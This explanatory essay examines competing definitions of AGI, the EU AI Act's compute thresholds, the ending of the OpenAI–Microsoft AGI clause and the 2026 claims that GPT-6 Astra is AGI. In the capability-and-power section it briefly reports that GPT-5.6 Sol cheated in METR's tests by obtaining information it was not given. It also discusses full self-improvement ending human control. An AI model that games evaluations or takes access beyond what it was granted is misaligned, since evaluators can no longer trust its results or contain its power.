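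Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition still relies on the human yardstick, and sets it very high. A system that could learn to surpass people at everything except comforting a frightened child would not qualify. Measuring learning speed also still requires choosing tasks. Suppose one system needs 1 hour to learn a typical office task and 100 hours to learn a laboratory procedure, while another needs 10 hours for either. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the second system learns faster on average (10 hours against 50.5). If 95 percent of tasks are office work, the first learns faster (about 6 hours against 10). Goldfeder and colleagues say only useful tasks should count, but leave others to define usefulness.

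### Which people, and which tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that "human-level" is not a fixed standard. People differ in ability, schooling, culture and the tools they have. The human score on ARC Prize's games, for example, depended on whether it was based on the testers who finished each game or on the average tester. Evaluators can solve much of this problem by specifying the people, the tools and the time limit, but they are then comparing the system with those people rather than with humanity as a whole.

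Majumdar's measure of generality also depends on the distribution of tasks, or how often each kind comes up, so a model has no single true score. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of writing tasks and 20 percent of tasks that involve diagrams. Its overall success rate is 76 percent if four in five tasks are writing, but 34 percent if four in five involve diagrams.

That much is right, but several of the theorems Majumdar builds on it are weaker than they look. The proof that generality is relative compares two extreme distributions, one made up entirely of a single task the agent does well and the other of a single task it does badly. Nobody would use either to test for general intelligence. The proof doesn't establish whether two sensible, broad sets of tasks would lead to different verdicts on a real system.

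Another theorem is supposed to show that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. Suppose the standard allows failure on 5 percent of tasks and the system currently fails on 1 percent. To make it fall short, someone would have to replace more than 4 percent of the tasks with ones it can't do. A tiny change is enough only if the system was already very close to the limit, which is true of any test with a passing score. In a related proof about robustness, a system counts as failing if its performance drops on any share of altered tasks, however small, even when the definition explicitly allows some drops.

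Majumdar also claims that no evaluator can reliably tell from a finite sample whether a system meets the standard. The example in the proof contradicts this. It compares two sets of tasks. The system never fails on the first, and on the second it fails more often than the standard allows, say 10 percent of the time. An evaluator could try 50 tasks and reject the system if it failed at any of them. This rule would always give the right verdict on the first set and would wrongly pass the system on the second only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50). However, a finite sample can't reliably distinguish a failure rate just below the limit from one just above it.

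Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, which applies to nearly any question about how programs behave, to show that AGI is undecidable. This means that no program could correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could write an agent that first runs some other program and then, if that program stops, behaves like a known AGI. The checker's output for this agent would reveal whether the other program stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine that.

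However, this argument depends on agents that can run forever, and Majumdar's definition limits every agent's time and memory. A checker could run a limited agent on each task until it answered or ran out of time. With a finite list of tasks, this would always produce a verdict, although it might take impossibly long.

Even if AGI were undecidable, that would rule out only a method that works for all possible agents. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs will stop, and an evaluator can likewise test one model on a sample of tasks. Majumdar concludes that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error. That is fair criticism of forecasters who don't say which tasks count, but a forecast that specifies the tasks, the passing score and the budget is an ordinary prediction.

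### Uneven ability and the single scale

GPT-6 Astra shows why an overall comparison with people can mislead. With OpenAI's memory features, it learned ARC Prize's games in far fewer moves than people did, yet none of its work on Epoch AI's staff tasks met the standard expected of an employee. In Epoch's pilot experiment, it mistook the effects of its own faulty setup for a finding, which a person who learned unfamiliar games that quickly would probably not do.

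Whether a system with uneven abilities is above or below human level depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose a person scores 60 at both learning games and planning research, while a model scores 100 at the first and 30 at the second. If the two abilities count equally, the model's overall score is 65, compared with the person's 60. If games count for only a third of the total, the model's score drops to about 53, and the person's is still 60.

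Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no choice of weights is the correct one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and consider it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. But there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type matters. For any formula that produces a single score, there could be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They conclude that minds do not lie on a line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence.

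Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI has a different architecture and origin and so tends to fail where people would not. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody takes this to show that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't establish that a machine has general intelligence.

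The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, therefore warns that AI could far exceed people in important ways without ever resembling them, so anyone waiting for a humanlike machine might be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in saying that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. The correlations that led Spearman to propose *g* are well established, so a single score loses less information about people than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. A single score is more of a problem for comparing people with machines, because correlations within each group do not show how to rank a person against a machine.

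Some comparisons don't need a scale. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher no matter how much weight each task gets. GPT-6 Astra probably comes close to outranking the original ChatGPT in this way, but not to outranking a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They also observe that humans would be helpless in the deep sea or in interstellar space, but people have built submarines and sent probes beyond the planets, which few other animals seem likely to do.

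### Why people keep comparing machines with people

Goertzel, who helped name AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and the other early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it, since they saw no reason to think that humans were the most intelligent beings possible. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount his explanation of why researchers use it anyway, which is that AGI is an abstract idea with no necessary connection to humans, whereas human-level AGI is a concrete target that makes systems easier to evaluate and compare.

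People are also the only example of general intelligence on which nearly everyone agrees. Goldfeder and colleagues say this is why the Hendrycks and Morris teams both base their definitions on human abilities. Chen and colleagues also assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the view that they don't. A definition that excluded people would leave researchers with no clear case to check it against. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes should not be the standard instead, but what apes understand is disputed.

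The human yardstick also has a practical use. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. An employer choosing between a person and a machine for a job needs to know how the two compare at that job, even if both are poor at it by some absolute standard. Employers also design jobs around what one trained person can do, and courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done.

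Many of these arrangements take ordinary human abilities for granted. A medical licensing exam doesn't check whether candidates will remember tomorrow what a patient told them today, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam will, but a machine might pass and still forget. To discover where such assumptions fail, evaluators have to compare machines with people one ability at a time, since an overall score could hide the weakness that matters.

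Comparison with people becomes much less informative once a system is better than all of them. On Morris and colleagues' grid, any two chess programs that can beat every human get the same grade, even if one always beats the other. Chess programmers therefore rate their programs by having them play each other.

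## The argument that no AGI threshold matters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the four-part account of agent reliability, do not expect the arrival of AGI to change much by itself. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of general ability will have sudden effects on the world, whichever definition of AGI people choose. Similarly, little changed outside chess when computers overtook the best human players around the turn of the century. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AI is important. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

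### Why nobody can act on a declaration

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb immediately changed the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property. When OpenAI released o3, for example, Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

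They then imagine a system built like o3 but much more competent. It always finds the right web page, and it can download and run any program it needs. For example, it would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. Such a system would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn from experience unless its developer retrained it. If one user taught it to work with a new software library, the next user would have to teach it again. If a company declared this system AGI, its customers would learn very little about whether the system could do their work.

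They think a better definition would not solve this problem. Definitions based on a system's effects, like the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the world as much as the system. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to test. Benchmark scores are easy to measure, but developers can raise them without making a system more useful.

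The claim that the definition makes no difference is too strong. If AGI means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, reaching it would be an enormous economic change by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people would notice the change long before anyone could confirm that a system met the definition. That is a good reason to ignore declarations of AGI, but AGI in this sense would still matter. A declaration can also matter because a contract gives it consequences, as one between Microsoft and OpenAI did.

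### Why the effects depend on slow adoption

Several steps separate a new model from its economic effects. Narayanan illustrates them with software in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. LLMs are the invention, and a code editor that uses them is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people may expect software tailored to each of them. The later steps require companies to train staff and reorganize their work, and governments to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to get that far. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged less than 3 percent.

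Narayanan and Kapoor add that the parts of the economy that improve least will hold back the rest. The same thing happens within a single job. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose drafting takes 30 percent of a lawyer's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The lawyer can then handle about 1.37 times as many cases. If drafting took no time at all, the figure would rise only to 1.43.

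What counts as "most economically valuable work" also changes with automation. As automation makes a task cheaper, the task accounts for less of the economy's value, and workers move to tasks that machines do not yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar lesson about the rivalry between the United States and China. Because knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, they expect the country that uses AI better to gain more than the one that reaches AGI a few months earlier.

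The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra questioned the speed limit in a conversation with Narayanan, published in Asterisk as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan held that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, which takes time. Cotra asked what would happen if models got better at transferring what they learn from fields where data are easy to collect. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games makes that improvement more plausible than it was in 2025, though a particular company's practices take much longer to learn than a short game.

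### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the many people who expect AGI to be dangerous as soon as it exists are confusing capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, with power, the ability to change the environment. Their example is the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials and giving directions to people, which a system can do only if somebody lets it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI under supervision because failures are costly, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive where necessary.

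The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a sufficiently capable system can sometimes obtain power that nobody granted it. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, for example, it obtained information that the testers had not meant to give it. People can therefore control a system's power only as well as they can secure its surroundings. This makes the ability to break into computers more worrying than most other capabilities, and a system could have it without being AGI.

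### Gradual effects and the evidence of 2026

Software engineering is a good test of the prediction because AI is especially capable there and programmers have adopted it quickly. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software.

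The speed-up formula gives a rough idea of why. If writing code became eight times faster and releases rose by 30 percent, then writing code had taken about 26 percent of the time. Even if it became instantaneous, releases would rise by only about 36 percent. These figures are approximate because more lines do not necessarily mean faster work, but 26 percent fits earlier studies, in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. The rest of the job includes deciding what to build, checking it and taking responsibility when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep this work even as models improve, partly because society can insist on it.

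The job figures also show gradual change. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Three years at that rate would leave about 9 percent fewer jobs than otherwise, a substantial but gradual effect. New York added a question about AI to its mass-layoff filings in March 2025. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had answered yes, and its filing covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in that period. Employers fill in the form themselves, so the true number may be higher.

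A survey of more than 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, complicates part of their argument. Only 2 percent had made large staff cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. This supports the claim that AI itself has replaced few workers. But it also shows that businesses act on predictions about AI, so an announcement of AGI could lead to layoffs even if the system could not do the workers' jobs.

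Mathematics changed much faster, as AI resolved many of its best-known open problems within months. A mathematician can use a computer-checked proof without a license, a new supply chain or a reorganized office. The contrast with software supports the idea that bottlenecks determine how quickly AI changes a field. But it also shows that a field with few bottlenecks can change abruptly, and other fields may have fewer than they appear to.

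A year and a half of evidence can't confirm that AI's economic effects will take decades, and most of the evidence on software predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Narayanan (2026) later defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, but only "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI, breaks with past patterns. Even then, Narayanan said, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

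### AGI as a goal for research

A goal can shape what people do even if reaching it would change nothing. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI does this badly. They describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and say that talk of AGI worsens all of them:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word for different goals and overlook their disagreement.
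- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot refute anything.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what society should want as a purely technical matter.
- Goal lottery: money, prestige or luck decides which goals people pursue, whatever the goals' merits.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
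- Normalized exclusion: experts in other fields and the people whom AI affects have little say in the goals.

Chasing benchmark records is their example of a goal lottery. A record brings publicity and funding even when the benchmark poorly predicts how a model performs in use. They apply this to Chollet's ARC puzzles, which were supposed to encourage new approaches but, in their view, became another leaderboard that attracted intense media attention. In 2026, teams built software tailored to ARC's public games, which partly supports this criticism, but the competition also produced useful research on learning from very little data.

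Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. For example, some of the computing power now used for AGI could go to other approaches. A team building AGI would have to decide whom to consult and what counts as an error, which a team helping nurses detect drug interactions would already know.

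They reject the reply that researchers need only define AGI better, though they grant that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps. They argue that people usually want AGI as a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word encourages hype however carefully a researcher defines it. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. They answer that people already know how to test whether a technology meets its users' needs, but such a test works only after someone has specified the users and the needs.

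### Rules that do not mention AGI

The European Union already regulates broadly capable AI models, whether or not they match human abilities. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which *Article 51* relies on, covers models that have "significant generality", are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

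These words are about as vague as any definition of AGI, so the European Commission added a threshold for training compute. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

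The compute threshold is only a guide. A model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is general enough, and one above it may not. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose however much computation its training took. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

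The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to count as general-purpose. The version with 405 billion parameters took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and falls under the stricter rules.

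All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

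The law is workable partly because its lower limit is so low. Lawyers might argue about whether an unusual small model shows "significant generality", but the systems in dispute as possible AGI are far above that limit. Training computation is also easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a crude measure of ability because it misses gains that need no further training, such as those GPT-6 Astra got from OpenAI's memory features.

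### Thresholds for particular abilities

The AI Act doesn't rely on the concept of AGI, but it still sets thresholds. Toner recommends that people who expect AI to cause a sudden change should name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why. Leading AI companies' safety policies similarly set limits for particular abilities, such as attacking computer networks or speeding up AI research.

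Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

METR had published an assessment five days earlier, which Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. If the contributions are additive, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice.

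Anthropic's announcement supports the argument that the concept of AGI is unnecessary. The company could apply its rule without deciding whether its models were AGI, and the rule concerned something it could at least try to measure. A policy threshold also doesn't have to mark a sudden change in the world. For example, drivers need to know the speed limit even though a car doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that speed.

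Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim, that no capability threshold will have sudden effects, is less secure. If AI does its share of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the speed-up formula shows research going twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. At 100 percent, human labor no longer limits the pace. The same formula that gives modest gains from automating part of a job therefore gives very large ones as the last human tasks disappear, unless something else holds research back. Limited computing power, slow experiments and the need for real-world data would probably slow it, though nobody knows by how much.

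Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in 2025 that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement (RSI), and called for early warning of it. They noted that either AGI or RSI could arrive without the other. In September 2026, Narayanan still expected no abrupt change even if AI did every task that people could specify, because people would handle the work between those tasks. But he thought that "full RSI", in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, could end human control, and that it was a better target for regulation than training computation. He was in effect accepting that full RSI, though not AGI, is a threshold that matters a great deal.

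AI research does not seem to have reached that point. Salvaggio reports that Claude had written 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code by May, but the highest level of automation was still at zero in the company chart that Narayanan discussed in September. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. METR's estimate relied on benchmarks, so it may be a poor guide to open-ended research.

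A threshold for a particular ability can also be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The AI Act may not help much, because a model that speeds up research inside the company that developed it could fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model until the company puts it on the market.

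## Who says AGI has arrived, and what depended on the answer

For several years, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold its models, stood to lose commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies dropped that arrangement in April 2026. Just over four months later, OpenAI's president told reporters that he believed the company had reached AGI.

### The contract with Microsoft

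OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published its charter in April 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." and states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the term into OpenAI's business dealings. In July 2019, OpenAI announced a partnership with Microsoft because it needed a great deal of capital for computing power. OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

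This arrangement suited the mission, since investors could profit from the earlier products without owning AGI. But it required both companies to know when AGI had arrived, and the charter's wording was too vague for that. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

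A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A system that could do every office job would fail the test if it cost more to run than customers would pay, while a very profitable program for placing advertisements might pass. The reported wording was also open to dispute because it required the ability to generate the profits, which OpenAI might have claimed years before earning them.

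In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure would remain the only cloud service through which developers could get OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

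The trigger disappeared on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license to its models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both concluded from this last phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

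### What a yes or a no was worth

While the clause lasted, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft from a finding that it hadn't, because verified AGI would have freed OpenAI to sell its models through Microsoft's competitors. The panel weakened OpenAI's position, since the company could no longer end Microsoft's rights by its own judgment.

Despite the clause, Microsoft also had reason to want OpenAI's models to be good enough to count as AGI. According to Foley, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI's commitments made up 45 percent, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. OpenAI would be more likely to pay for those orders if its models were that good.

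The April amendment gave both companies much of what they wanted without anyone having to decide whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI could now sell through any cloud provider, and it already had deals with Amazon and Google. Microsoft got a license that would continue after AGI arrived. Analysts at Foley's firm suggested other motives. Wes Miller thought the change would help distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking in its customers, and David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working with Anthropic.

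In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies claiming an AGI milestone for themselves were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He proposed economic growth of 10 percent as the real benchmark. Microsoft stood to lose from such a declaration at the time, but he may still have been right that a company should not grade itself. Eight months later, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to bring in outside experts.

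### Brockman, Altman and Huang

In April 2026, Greg Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said he thought the AGI era had begun. He said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognize, he said, but it had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing".

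The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters or in written notes is a detail, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead call the notes a workaround for a missing ability.

Brockman was vaguer at the launch briefing on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange more fully. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that no contract depended on the term any longer and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Six months earlier, the same belief would have raised the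 question of whether OpenAI was about to call in the expert panel.

His answer is hard to reconcile with the charter, because whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work is a factual question, however difficult, while nobody can test whether a spiritual concept has arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more dismissive. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast around the same time. Siegler agreed that it had become a marketing term and thought OpenAI was largely to blame.

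The plainest declaration came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip supplier Nvidia. On September 6, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra, and added that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online next. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built the OpenAI data center there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that Crusoe was raising about $3 billion.

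Huang gave no definition. In March, he had accepted one from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang said AI could already do this, then added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable forever. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call in late August, shortly before his September post, Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

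### How much an interested claim is worth

Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did. That doesn't make his claim false, but he would probably have welcomed a major customer's new model in much the same words whether or not it was AGI, so his post is weak evidence either way. Brockman knew far more about Astra than Huang did, but he had an incentive too. He was launching the model, and Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing for a potential $850 billion stock flotation.

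Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The essay is better evidence than Huang's post that people inside OpenAI thought their models were unusually powerful, although Pachocki was writing about danger, not whether Astra met a definition of AGI.

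Critics also have positions to protect. Marcus, a well-known skeptic, has a public bet on the outcome. His first response, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), nevertheless called the system impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra wrote explicit symbolic models of the games it played, and he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed such models. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not skeptics. He was harsher after Huang's post, calling it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

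Academic specialists mostly doubted the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was sure it would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He may well be right, but such a failure would rule out AGI only if AGI must match people at everything, and Chen and colleagues don't think it must.

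Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions. She said that "economically valuable" contains a value judgment, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. She did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short either, so her argument supports withholding a verdict.

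By October, critics were questioning the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's records relied on heavily optimized prompts. Prompt optimization does not explain Astra's near-perfect result on ARC Prize's games, which depended on general memory features. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since come close to that result, so anyone who called Astra AGI because of the games should also call Argon AGI.

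Some economists look to investors for a less partisan judgment of whether AGI has arrived, because investors have money at risk whichever way they judge. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Basil Halperin explains that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect many things at once, including competition between AI companies that may keep profits low. On the first trading day after Huang's post, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15 percent while Nvidia fell 2 percent.

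Halperin prefers real interest rates, the return on government bonds after inflation. As a rule of thumb, they should rise about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, so if investors expected Nadella's 10 percent growth, real rates would be near 10 percent. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to spending on data centers, but Astra added little to them. He also cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that the releases disappointed investors.

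If investors are well informed, bond prices can be evidence against imminent explosive growth, but they are much weaker evidence about general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable systems to spread slowly through the economy, and in that case real interest rates would barely move on the day AGI arrived.

### Tests that people proposed beforehand

A better way to check a claim from someone who stands to gain from it is to compare the system with standards that other people set earlier. The AGI Society, which represents the research community that adopted the term, did this a week after the launch. Neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test, so the society compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed.

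Astra's results were strong but uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, but 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents complete tasks using a computer's command line. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2 percent with tools.

Several of the older proposals had no result for Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something that its designers cannot explain through its design. This is much less demanding for a neural network than for a program with hand-written rules, because a network's developers can seldom explain in detail how it produced even a routine answer.

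The list also includes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A language model cannot attempt this without a robot. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI and noted that researchers had not evaluated Astra directly on some proposed dimensions of intelligence.

It also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, disclosed within days of the AGI claims, came from a more capable internal model. Astra turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

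One of the most specific proposals is a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, leaving out anything physical, and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

| Human standard | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the characters' motives; do much the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
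| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert written mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify |

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At face value, those stakes made sense for Brundage only if he thought success was at least 91 percent likely (20,000/22,000). But both men promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the bet mainly decides who chooses the charity.

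A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges may count a task even if no company has built a system for it, so a missing result does not yet count as a failure. They may also consider how general the successful systems are, since ten separate specialized systems would not qualify.

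On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. His claim is now hardest to defend for the proof-conversion task, given what Astra did with the Navier–Stokes solution, but the agreed trial is stricter and requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's performance in ARC Prize's games is relevant to the video-game task, but those games are small, and the bet covers almost any new game.

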